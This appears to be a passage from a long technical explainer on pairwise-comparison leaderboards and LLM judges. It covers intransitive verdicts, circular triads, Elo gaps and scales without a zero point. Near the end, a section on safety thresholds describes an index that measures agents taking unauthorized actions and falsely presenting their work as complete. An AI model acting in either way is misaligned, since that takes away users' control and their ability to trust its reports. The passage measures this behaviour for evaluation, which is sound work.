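Even a judge with no favourite can give verdicts that no ranking fits. If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, then whichever answer a ranking puts first, the judge preferred another to it. Three items in such a loop form a circular triad. Preferences without loops are transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A leaderboard combines all its verdicts into one order, so its builders need to know how often and why judges' preferences are intransitive.

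### Weak and strong transitivity

Judges sometimes change their minds about a pair, so psychologists state the rule in terms of probabilities. Suppose that A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. The two common conditions are:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** A beats C at least half the time.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

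In the example used earlier to fit the Bradley–Terry model, chatbot A beat chatbot B in 70% of votes, B beat chatbot C in 60% and A beat C in 65%. These results satisfy the weak condition but not the strong one, because A's 65% against C is less than its 70% against B.

Thurstone's law with fixed means always satisfies the weak condition. The win rate Φ((μᵢ − μₖ) / σᵢₖ) is above one half exactly when μᵢ is greater than μₖ, so unequal variances and correlated utilities can't change which item wins more often. Because the means are numbers, their order can't contain a cycle. A cycle that persists as votes accumulate therefore refutes every version of the law with fixed means, including the covariance model that Ameli and colleagues proposed for Arena.

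The Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's Case V also satisfy the strong condition, since their win rates depend only on the gap between two scores. Win rates under Thurstone's general law can violate it. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. A and B are versions of one chatbot and their utilities are highly correlated, so σ is 0.3 for that pair and 1 for the other two pairs. A then beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time, but A beats C only 73% of the time.

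### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith proposed a measure of a judge's consistency, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply to language models. The judge compares every pair of n items once, without ties. If item i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of circular triads is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

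The first term counts all the triads. Every transitive triad has exactly one item that beats the other two, and an item with s wins plays that part in s(s − 1)/2 triads, so the subtraction leaves only the circular ones. The largest possible T is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − T / (largest possible T)

Suppose five items have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. They form 10 triads, and the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8, so 2 triads are circular. Five items can have at most 5 circular triads, so ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

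The coefficient does not show which items the judge compared inconsistently. The item with four wins beat every other item, so it belongs to no cycle. Both circular triads are among the other four items. Two is the maximum for four items, so ζ for those four alone is zero. Anyone who only wants the winner can trust this judge's verdicts, but they provide little basis for ranking the rest.

A judge who flips coins makes a quarter of triads circular on average, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts on a triad are loops. With five items, such a judge has an average ζ of 0.5, scores 0.6 or more 47% of the time, and scores a perfect 1 about one time in eight. With 30 items, the average falls to 0.09, so a ζ of 0.6 would be strong evidence that a judge sees real differences.

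### Where cycles come from

Noise between nearly equal items is the least interesting cause of intransitive judgments. If three answers are equally good, even a careful judge in effect chooses at random. If instead A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time and that only 2% of triads are circular. Collecting more verdicts on each pair removes these cycles unless the items are equal.

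Collecting more verdicts does not remove cycles if a judge weighs attributes differently from pair to pair. The psychologist Amos Tversky demonstrated this in 1969 with five gambles, in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed each pair 20 times to eight students, whom he had picked because they seemed prone to cycles in a first session. Most of them tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, where the chances looked much alike, but the better chance when comparing the two extremes.

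An LLM judge could do the same with accuracy and clarity, for example by picking the more accurate answer if the accuracy scores differ by at least two points and the clearer one otherwise.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 7 |

The judge picks B over A and C over B for clarity, but picks A over C for accuracy. The judge makes no random errors and will repeat this cycle every time.

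Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober replied to Tversky in 2011 that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having circular preferences, because they may hold one consistent order today and another tomorrow. In any consistent order, at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" are true. If every choice comes from some consistent order, the three win rates around the cycle can therefore add up to at most 200%. Three rates of 60% violate weak stochastic transitivity but stay within this limit, while three rates of 80% exceed it. They re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that much of the supposed evidence for circular preferences was compatible with shifting but consistent ones.

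The argument rests on an effect that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, in which voters who each rank the options consistently produce a circular majority. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in a set of logic questions, with three measures of performance as the voters.

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
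| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two measures out of three, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects, but they searched among 23 models, which form 1,771 triads. Even if the three measures ranked models at random, about one triad in 18 would be circular. Cycles are therefore easy to find among so many triads, and finding them in 51 subjects does not show that they are common.

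Differences between prompts can produce a cycle, just as differences between voters can. Suppose that three chatbots' answers vary in quality from prompt to prompt, and a perfect judge always picks the better answer. A's answers score 2, 4 or 9 points, B's score 1, 6 or 8, and C's score 3, 5 or 7. Each chatbot's three scores are equally likely and independent of the other chatbots' scores. All three chatbots average 5 points, yet A beats B in five of the nine possible match-ups, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. Thurstone's law rules out such a cycle only because it assumes that utilities are normally distributed.

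In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) looked for cycles in data from LLM judges that had scored every answer separately, so cycles could arise only when results were combined across questions. For each judge, they took seven similar AI models and five questions at a time and recorded which model in each pair won more questions. At least one cycle appeared in 34.7% of 3,600 such sets. Each set has 35 triads, so the share of triads that were circular must have been far lower. With only five questions, luck probably explains many of the cycles.

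*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to a single language model answering many times. The model's choices may draw on several coherent orders, and pooling the choices can create a cycle that none of the orders contains. Leaderboard votes are poorly suited to testing such explanations because each Arena vote covers only one pair, so the data rarely contain a complete triad for any one prompt or person.

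### How often LLM judges produce cycles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two judges on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions that evaluators use to compare each model with a fixed baseline. It used four trios of models, from clearly different to closely matched, and averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of every pair. GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on 4% to 8% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%.

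The second range comes close to the coin-flip rate of 25%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Xu and colleagues allowed ties, which they defined as any average probability between 47.5% and 52.5%. With ties, three comparisons can produce 27 patterns of outcomes, of which 14 count as non-transitive and only 2 are cycles. A judge who chose win, loss or tie at random would therefore violate transitivity 52% of the time. Xu and colleagues also report results without the tie band, and these can be compared with the 25% rate.

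| Share of instructions | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Non-transitive, counting near-ties | 4.0–8.5% | 20.9–22.9% |
| Outright cycles | 0.3–2.9% | 0.3–2.0% |

By this stricter measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced fewer cycles than GPT-4-Turbo in two of the four trios. This does not make it a good judge, because the order of the answers changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, and averaging over both orders left mostly near-ties. Xu and colleagues suspect that the remaining preferences came from other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which do not produce cycles on their own.

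Xu and colleagues attribute the cycles partly to position bias and partly to the judge's own reasoning. Position bias is well supported. In the most closely matched trio, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts all stayed the same on 217 instructions when the order of the answers was swapped, and only one of those instructions produced a non-transitive result, compared with 67 of the other 588. That single case is weak evidence for a separate flaw in reasoning, but their test of prompts gives a better hint. When GPT-4-Turbo had to explain its reasoning before choosing, the order of the answers affected it less, but outright cycles rose from 23 to 47. Perhaps it applied different criteria to different pairs, as Tversky's students did.

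*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a large collection of human preferences between long answers, reports violation rates on a sample of its data of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The meaning of these rates also depends on definitions. Jahan and colleagues call a triad untestable if one answer wins both its comparisons, because the remaining verdict cannot create a cycle. If the rates cover only testable triads, all three are well below the 50% expected from a judge that chooses at random.

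The most recent evidence suggests that ties cause most violations of transitivity. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a flipped verdict as a tie. Every judge's rate of outright cycles was 0.0%. In 4% to 29% of triads, however, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie.

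A sensible judge will often give intransitive ties. Suppose three texts deserve 5.0, 5.3 and 5.6 points, and the judge ignores differences below half a point. The judge will tie the first text with the second and the second with the third, but prefer the third to the first. Thurstone's threshold account of ties predicts the same pattern.

Such violations also do little harm to a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the gap between the two scores, so a reversal between items with similar scores barely changes it. Gemma 3 4B kept only 22% of its verdicts on the school texts when the order changed, while GPT-5.4 nano kept 78%. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69.

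Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with a judge's consistency on the pairs that people had placed furthest apart. It correlated at −0.61 with the rate of non-transitive triads, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Brocai and Becker conclude that intransitivity is too weak a signal for choosing a judge, but 12 points are too few to establish that, since −0.61 is not a small correlation. The result for distant pairs is strong enough to recommend checking consistency on those pairs first.

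### Consistency within a run and between runs

A judge can be consistent within one set of comparisons and still produce a different ranking the next time. Pokharel and colleagues give two extreme cases. A judge that puts the items in a random order and then answers according to that order has a perfect ζ, but its rankings from two runs are unrelated. Another judge might repeat the same cycles every time, so its ζ would be low but its rankings would never change.

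They had three small open models decide which of two homeless households was more vulnerable and, in a separate task, which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. In each run, a model judged a random 40% of all pairs, and a program combined the verdicts into a ranking. Kendall's τ measures how well the rankings from two runs agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

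| Judge | ζ, families | τ, families | ζ, patients | τ, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.839 | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.793 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.897 |

For families, Llama was the most consistent within a run and Qwen was the most stable between runs. For patients, the three models were equally stable for practical purposes. All the ζ values are far from what random choices would produce. In pools of this size, a ζ of 0.793 means that about 5% of triads were circular. Neither measure can detect a judge that is always unfair to the same people.

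Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of circular triads stayed constant as the number of items grew. In a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced items, the share should fall, so they infer that LLM judges do not find distant pairs easier in the way this model predicts. But they varied the number of items by drawing random subsets from one pool. A random triad from a random subset is a random triad from the pool, so the expected share would be constant for any judge. The inference also conflicts with Brocai and Becker's results, in which every judge was more consistent on distant pairs.

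### Baselines without cycles

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged over all the instructions and both presentation orders. Averaging mostly cancels out cycles on single instructions. When they used a random order and a single verdict per comparison, they found one cycle: Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5 72B.

The ranking nevertheless depended on the baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only a fifth of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average, 61% of models kept their rank between any two rankings. This test is strict because two nearly equal models can swap places by luck, but the strong condition explains why real changes can also occur without a cycle.

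If strong stochastic transitivity holds and A beats B, then A does at least as well as B against every possible baseline. When only the weak condition holds, A can do worse than B against some baselines. In an earlier example, A beat B in 60% of comparisons, but against a specialist, D, A won 50% and B won 90%. A therefore ranks above B when B is the baseline and below B when D is.

### Why ranked blocks cannot show cycles

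Forced-choice questionnaires offer no evidence on whether people's preferences are transitive. Pairwise choices among four statements can form 64 patterns, but a ranking can produce only 24 of them, and the other 40 all contain a cycle. Someone with cyclic preferences would have to break the cycle to complete the ranking, and their answers would not show that they had done so. A Thurstonian model's good fit to such data is therefore not evidence for or against transitivity.

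Questionnaires made of pairs usually can't reveal cycles either. Okada and colleagues, for example, used each statement in only one pair, so no three statements were all compared with one another. Cycles also can't appear when an LLM judge ranks several answers in one response. To look for them, a researcher has to take three items and present each of the three possible pairs separately.

### Remedies and what they hide

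Scoring a full round robin with the Bradley–Terry model removes the dependence on a single baseline. Xu and colleagues compared the rankings from both methods with Chatbot Arena's. When both methods corrected for answer length, the rank correlation was 0.964 for the round robin and 0.950 for the fixed baseline. The length correction made a much larger difference, raising the fixed-baseline correlation from 0.814 to 0.950. A round robin needs far more match-ups, but Xu and colleagues got nearly the same result by matching each new model with only a few opponents of similar strength.

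The Bradley–Terry model always produces an order, so it hides any cycle in the data. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two-thirds of votes, all three get the same score. A reader would think the three AI models were interchangeable, although each usually beats one of the others.

Averaging ranks over several measures also guarantees an order, but the order can depend on which models are included. In an example from Gordienko and colleagues, with 15 models answering questions about world history, adding Llama 2, which came last, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They note that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950 rules out a perfect method. It shows that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant alternatives and not simply copying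 one voter.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real rankings may be more regular. Majority cycles cannot occur if the models can be lined up, for instance from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others progressively lower in either direction from it. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and this condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them. An evaluator can check for it before publishing a majority ranking.

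Other statistical models allow cycles. Liu and colleagues use one that gives each AI model two numbers, x and y, instead of one score:

log-odds that i beats k = xᵢyₖ − yᵢxₖ

One method gives each model two numbers, x and y, and sets the log-odds that model i beats model j to xᵢyⱼ − xⱼyᵢ. If every y is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If y varies, the method can also represent cycles. For example, with (x, y) values of (0.89, 0) for A, (−0.45, 0.77) for B and (−0.45, −0.77) for C, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about two-thirds of the time. Someone choosing between two of these chatbots would get the right odds, which a single score for each chatbot cannot provide. However, the two numbers have no obvious meaning, and the method needs results for every pair, which Arena does not have.

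Liu and colleagues still convert their model into a single list, and any list contradicts at least one majority in a cycle. In the symmetrical example, three lists are equally good, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Their lists matched the observed votes better than those from five standard methods on sets with cycles, but two of those methods did better on sets without cycles. Liu and colleagues measured the match on the same votes that produced the lists, so the results do not show which method would best predict new votes.

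Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, remove the cycles before ranking. They reworded each of 80 questions four times, had an LLM judge compare 20 models on every version, and kept the half of the versions in each category with the fewest short cycles. With GPT-5 as the judge, the average rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.86 to 0.89, but in the humanities it fell from 0.91 to 0.88. Some of the discarded versions may have been badly worded, but others may have been ones on which the models had different strengths, and discarding those makes a single score fit better by removing evidence against it.

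Ranking models separately for each type of prompt keeps that evidence. If the cycle arises because one model is best at coding, another at writing and another at translation, three consistent rankings replace one misleading tie. The reader then has to decide how much each type of task matters. Each ranking uses fewer votes, so noise causes more cycles, and the better model may still differ between prompts within a category.

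Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found that the rate of intransitive judgments varied widely even between single prompts. Four LLM judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, and each judge produced at least one cycle on 33% to 50% of the documents. For the worst document, 30.4% of one judge's triads were circular, about what coin-flipping could produce, but average rates hide such documents. Repairing the overall ranking achieved little because the cycles were few and concentrated. Gupta and Kumar therefore recommend using cycles to find the documents on which a judge is unreliable.

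## Comparisons have no zero point and no fixed unit

Even when a judge's verdicts fit a single ranking perfectly, they don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Under Thurstone's law, a win rate depends only on (μᵢ − μₖ) / σᵢₖ, the difference between two mean utilities divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Adding the same number to every mean moves the zero point but leaves μᵢ − μₖ unchanged. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number changes the unit but leaves the fraction unchanged. The table gives three pairs of chatbots with uncorrelated utilities that would produce the same win rate.

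| | Mean utility of A | Mean utility of B | Standard deviation of each | A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| Shifted | −3 | −4 | 1 | 76% |
| Stretched | 10 | 5 | 5 | 76% |

If zero is the point where an answer becomes good enough to use, both chatbots in the first row are usually good enough and both in the second row almost never are. No number of votes between A and B could show which row is correct. Böckenholt's *Thurstonian-Based Analyses* (2006) cites Louis Guttman (1946) for this limit.

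### What a missing zero hides

A leaderboard without a zero point can't show whether its top model is good, safe or acceptable. It also can't show a change that affects every model equally. If every chatbot got worse by the same amount, the scores would not change.

Comparisons do reveal a change in one model if the others stay the same. In December 2023, Chiang, Li and colleagues reported in *New models & Elo system update*, a post on the LMSYS site, that the latest version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had done strangely badly over more than 5,000 votes. They could see this only because its opponents had not declined with it.

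Counting failures can show a change across the whole pool of models. Arena's leaderboard for agents measured how often an agent called a tool that did not exist. Arena retired this measure in November 2026 because leading models now rarely make the mistake, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which reposts the company's changelog. Pairwise votes on tool use would still have produced winners and losers, and would not have shown that the mistake had become rare.

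### The judge's noise is the unit

If the average utilities of two chatbots differ by 1, and each utility has a standard deviation of 1, the better chatbot wins 76% of votes, a lead of about 200 Elo points. If the standard deviations rise to 2, it wins only 64%, and its lead falls to about 99 points. The average utilities still differ by 1, but the unit of measurement, which depends on the standard deviations, has doubled.

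According to Böckenholt, this noise can include unmeasured attributes, differences between people, measurement error and faults in the statistical model. If each person chooses only once, the analyst cannot separate disagreement among voters from inconsistency within each voter. Votes from experts with similar tastes would therefore place the same chatbots further apart on the scale than votes from a mixed crowd, even if everyone in the crowd voted carefully.

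How ties are counted also changes the unit. In the earlier example of Thurstone's threshold, the same votes give the better chatbot a lead of about 130 Elo points if ties count as half-wins, and about 190 if ties are dropped.

### Reading a gap between two scores

Score gaps on a leaderboard are easiest to understand as win rates. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published Arena's scores for the first week of September 2026 in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The table shows some of the gaps as win rates, calculated with the Elo formula.

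| Models compared | Gap in points | Predicted win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|---|
| First and second, text | 2 | 50.3% |
| First and tenth, text | 15 | 52% |
| First and second, front-end coding | 35 | 55% |
| First and tenth, front-end coding | 172 | 73% |

Someone who used the tenth-best text model instead of the best would therefore lose very little, at least by the average voter's standards. These win rates count a tie as half a win, and where a board adjusts for style, they apply to answers with the same measured style.

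A gap of 15 points is also close to the margin of error. Since updating its ranking method, Arena has reported a range of possible ranks for each model, based on which confidence intervals overlap. In the September list, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points, give or take 5. Five other models in the top ten had intervals that reached above 1502, so by Arena's rule Claude Fable 5 could have ranked as low as sixth.

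The front-end models' scores were much further apart than the text models' scores. The front-end models may have differed more in ability, or voters may have agreed more about them because it is easy to see whether a web page works. Both explanations predict the same scores. To distinguish between them, an evaluator could show the same pairs of answers to several voters and measure how often the voters agree.

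### Where leaderboards put their zero

Because many sets of scores fit the votes equally well, every leaderboard needs a rule for choosing one. TTS Arena's *Ranking* explains that the site, which compares speech-generating models, centers its ratings on 1500. In Arena's extended version of the Bradley–Terry model, a penalty on large coefficients can also center the scores. If the program penalizes the sum of squared scores, it will choose the set whose average is zero, because shifting that set in either direction increases the sum without improving the fit. Arena usually adds 1000 to each score, which then puts the average score at 1000.

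Centering makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the pool. If ten models average 1000 and two new models enter 300 points above that average, the average rises by 50 points. Recentering on 1000 then lowers the score of each original model by 50 points, although none of them has changed.

Fixing one model's score avoids this. In May 2026, a commenter on Hacker News wrote that Arena fixed Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from December 2023, at 1114 points. The comment is unofficial, and Arena's policy and FAQ don't mention a fixed score, but ranking code that LMSYS published earlier used the same model and number. If Arena still does this, Claude Fable 5's score of 1507 means it should beat Mixtral in 91% of votes. That comparison is useful, but someone who doesn't know how good Mixtral was can't tell from it whether Claude Fable 5 is good enough.

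LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's open-source ranking software, shows the effect of such choices. Its sample analysis of votes released in July 2025 puts the top model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 1124. This scale and the one that produced 1507 have no common zero, so the 383-point difference does not measure how much the best chatbot improved in about a year.

Arena's agent leaderboard had the same problem, even though it does not use pairwise votes. Under its original methodology, users could approve or disapprove of an agent's work, which is a judgment about one item. But the leaderboard reported each model's effect relative to a baseline, typically an even mix of all the models. Effects measured against that mix always average zero, so they would not have shown a general rise in approval.

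On 18 November, Arena anchored these scores to a set of established models so that, as Releasebot reports, a score would not drop just because the field improved. Readers can also switch to the raw scores. Using several anchors is safer than using one, because a fault in one model's service moves the scale less. The new index scores do not come from head-to-head votes between agents, so the formula that turns Elo gaps into win rates does not apply to them, even though they look like Elo ratings. Claude Opus 5 (Max), for example, scores 1,246 on Arena's coding index.

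### Finding a zero that means something

An anchor gives the scale a fixed zero, but that zero may not be meaningful. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Böckenholt, 2004) addresses this problem with three methods for finding the origin and applies the approach to value judgments. It tests the methods by comparing nested models, where one model is a special case of another, to check whether the assumptions that fix the origin make the fit noticeably worse.

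Any such method has to add a judgment that would change if all the utilities shifted together. Comparing bundles does this, an approach that Böckenholt traces to Thurstone and Lyle Jones in 1957. Suppose that ordinary choices put gift x one unit above gift y, and gift z one unit above x. Their utilities are then a, a + 1 and a + 2 for y, x and z, with a unknown. If people are equally happy to receive x and y together or z alone, then

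a + (a + 1) = a + 2

so a is 1, and all three gifts have positive value. The method assumes that utilities add up, which fails for two copies of the same book or for a lamp and its bulb. Thurstone himself reported, in *The Measurement of Value*, an experiment that located the zero point and showed that subjective values were additive. Jones, Shuford and Bock (1960), in *A rational origin obtained by the method of contingent paired comparisons*, continued the search.

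Two parts of one chatbot answer can form a sensible bundle, although two separate answers do not. An evaluator could ask judges to compare an answer with and without its closing list of warnings. If most judges prefer the answer without them, the warnings have negative value in that answer. This comparison gives a zero point for the value of the warnings, but not for the value of the whole answer.

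Another design includes an item of known value. A study of preferences between outcomes, such as *Utility Engineering*, could include the option "nothing changes" and define its utility as zero. This would separate the outcomes a model wants from those it would rather avoid. The design assumes that every judge sees the item as neutral and compares it with the other items in the same way as it compares those items with each other.

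For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is a reference answer that experts have agreed is just acceptable. A fixed reference model, such as Arena-Hard's baseline, is a weaker reference point because the quality of its answers varies from prompt to prompt. It may answer one question very well and the next dangerously, so a 50% win rate against it does not represent a constant level of quality.

### Adding ratings to comparisons

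A third design combines comparisons with ratings of a few of the same items. Suppose three answers have Bradley–Terry scores of −1, 0 and 1, and a panel rates them 3, 4.5 and 6 on a seven-point scale where 4 means neutral. The ratings follow the line

rating = 4.5 + 1.5 × score

so neutral corresponds to a score of −0.33, and the second and third answers are on the good side of it. A stricter panel that rates every answer a point lower would put neutral at 0.33, which makes the second answer bad. The order is safe from the panel's severity, but the zero isn't. The method also assumes that ratings and choices reflect the same utilities, which will be wrong if judges notice style more when they see two answers together.

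In *Pair2Score*, Hallaç and Oğul (2026) tried to turn comparisons into absolute scores by training a small language model in two stages. The model first learned to tell which of two student essays had the better grammar, vocabulary or syntax, then learned to predict marks from 1 to 5. They used human marks in the second stage and derived the first stage's pairs from the same marks. The method's zero point therefore comes from the human marks, as it must in any such conversion.

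The gain from the comparison stage is also doubtful. Hallaç and Oğul tested eight versions of it on three traits and five parts of the data. At least one version beat ordinary training in 11 of the 15 cases, but if all nine methods were equally good, we would expect this in about 13. Averaged over the five parts, only 4 of the 24 combinations of version and trait did better than ordinary training.

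### Asking whether an answer is acceptable

Evaluators can also ask whether an item is acceptable. Market researchers do this because they have the same problem. Sawtooth Software, which makes survey tools, warns that choices of the best and worst items in a set show only relative liking. Its *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?* (2018) describes an anchored version of this method that places items above or below a threshold, such as whether the respondent would buy them.

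Arena's "both bad" button collects similar information. Suppose voters call an answer bad if its utility falls below a threshold, and every chatbot's utilities average one unit above that threshold, with a standard deviation of one unit. About 16% of answers are then bad, and if the two answers fail independently, both are bad in 2.5% of battles. If every chatbot improves by one unit, that figure falls to 0.05%, while all the win rates stay the same. (Real rates would be higher, because both chatbots often fail on hard prompts.) The share of "both bad" votes could show progress that the scores don't reflect, provided voters don't become more demanding and prompts don't become harder.

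The ranking discards the judgment that both answers were bad. LMSYS's early code gave each side half a win for "both bad", as it did for an ordinary tie, and Arena's current FAQ lists no separate rule. Treating two failures as a draw only pulls the two models' scores together. In battles that interrupt ordinary chats, voters can choose only A or B, so they cannot report that both answers were bad.

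Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a data set of 128,287 comparisons, instead codes a tie as 0.5 and "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. This keeps some record that the answers were bad, but a bad answer gets the same score as a good one that lost to a better one. A separate yes-or-no variable for acceptability would record bad answers without treating them as losses.

### Linking boards, judges and dates

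Scores from two leaderboards become comparable if enough of the same models appear on both and the boards measure the same quality. The scores should then be related by

score on board 2 = a × score on board 1 + b

where b corrects for the different zeros and a, which must be positive, corrects for the different units. Two shared models are enough to calculate a and b, and further models are needed to check the result. The September lists make such a check possible.

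| Model | Text | Front-end coding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 | 1629 | 122 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1504 | 1762 | 258 |
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | 1493 | 1661 | 168 |
| Kimi K3 (Max) | 1489 | 1674 | 185 |
| GLM-5.3 (Max) | 1482 | 1609 | 127 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1480 | 1670 | 190 |

The last column varies, so the boards differ in more than their zeros. They also differ in more than their units, because changing the unit never changes the order of two models, and Claude Fable 5 is ahead of Claude Opus 5 (High) on text but behind it on front-end coding. The margins of error are too small to explain this reversal. The boards measure different abilities, so IT之家 is right to warn against comparing scores across them. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 122 points more in front-end coding than on text, yet it ranked first on text and eighth in front-end coding.

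*Polyrating* (2024) proposes a system that estimates ratings for several tasks together and, by its account, makes them directly comparable between tasks. It also uses existing benchmark scores to reduce the cost of human evaluation for a new task by up to 77%. Sharing information this way can make estimates more precise, but comparing levels between tasks still depends on the system's assumptions, because raising every model's score on one task by 100 points would not change the predicted votes within that task.

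The models and the method can change even on a single board. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards, including coding, using only votes from 1 July onward. It did not do this for the text board, so the two scores in the table may describe slightly different versions of the service. Arena's search board has also used a plain Bradley–Terry fit since August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently. Linking two boards through a shared model requires that the model behave the same way on both, so a shared name is not enough.

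Leaderboards link scores from different dates through models that stay in the pool. Arena's policy requires at least one publicly available model in every battle, and the company still uses old battles against retired models when it fits the scores. A chain of opponents therefore connects the newest models with those of 2023. Errors build up along this chain. If each of nine links has an independent standard error of 5 points, the whole chain has a standard error of 15.

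Changes in the unit are harder to spot. Suppose one generation of chatbots beats its predecessor by one unit of utility when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the next generation improves by the same amount after the standard deviation has risen to 2, perhaps because the site has attracted a more varied public. The leaderboard will show a gain of 200 points followed by one of 99, and progress will seem to have slowed by half. Fixing Mixtral at 1114 would not correct this. The site could instead correct it by asking current voters to rejudge a sample of old battles, because any change in the win rates would then come from the voters.

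The same method works when an evaluator replaces human voters with an LLM judge. The voters and the LLM should first judge the same set of answers. If the LLM differs only in being less noisy, its scores will be further apart but in the same order, and a single multiplier can correct them.

### Thresholds in safety decisions

A company deciding whether to let an agent send emails needs to know how often the agent will send one without permission. Knowing that the agent ranks third of 27 doesn't help, because all 27 may be too unreliable or all may be safe enough. This is a strong argument for absolute measures, which Arena has begun to publish. Its Alignment Index, introduced in October (Arena, 2026), compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. The index covers unauthorized actions, false claims about what the user said and work wrongly presented as complete.

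Within six weeks, changes to the index also gave good reason not to rely on absolute measures. On 17 November, Releasebot reports, Arena began reviewing every sampled session in full, used LLM judges from several laboratories and clarified the rules for doubtful cases. For example, an agent acts without authorization if it schedules a newsletter when the user only asked whether it was scheduled yet. Measured failure rates generally rose, while the rankings stayed broadly the same. A model's measured failure rate could have risen from 4% to 7%, exceeding a 5% limit, without any change in its behavior.

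The models' order stayed the same when their measured failure rates rose under the new method, which is a fair point in favor of rankings. The higher rates are probably closer to the truth, because the old method missed failures that users hadn't noticed. But the order was stable partly because rankings can't show that every model was doing worse than it seemed.

Evaluators can also measure drift in absolute ratings if they keep the evidence. When the rules change, they can apply the old and new rules to the same sessions and report both rates. After changing two other agent measures in the autumn, Arena promised to recalculate past scores. Changing one thing at a time would also make it easier to tell how much each change contributed. The November update changed the coverage, the judges and the rules together, and the published note does not separate their effects.

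Developers sometimes prefer a relative rule, under which a new version must be no less safe than the last one. This is practical if the last version was acceptable, and comparing the two directly on the same prompts cancels much of the effect of the judge's severity. But small declines can accumulate. A version that is 10 Elo points worse than its predecessor still wins 49% of comparisons with it, which most tests would not distinguish from a tie. After ten such steps, the newest version is 100 points worse than the first and would win 36% of comparisons with it. Comparing every new version with the same accepted version would reveal the decline.

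An average score isn't enough to establish safety, even with a well-placed threshold, because safety often depends on the worst answers. Suppose two models' answers average two units above the line between safe and unsafe. If the standard deviation is one unit for the first model and half a unit for the second, 2.3% of the first model's answers are unsafe, but only 0.003% of the second's. Pairwise scores mix this variation with the judge's noise, so they can't reliably tell the two models apart. An evaluator has to count the unsafe answers, using a written definition and enough cases to find rare ones.

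## Reliability of a comparative scale and of its judges

A scale built from comparisons is reliable if its scores would stay much the same with other judges, or with the same judges on another day. Researchers in education have studied such reliability closely, because some schools and examiners assess students' work by comparing it in pairs.

### Comparing essays instead of marking them

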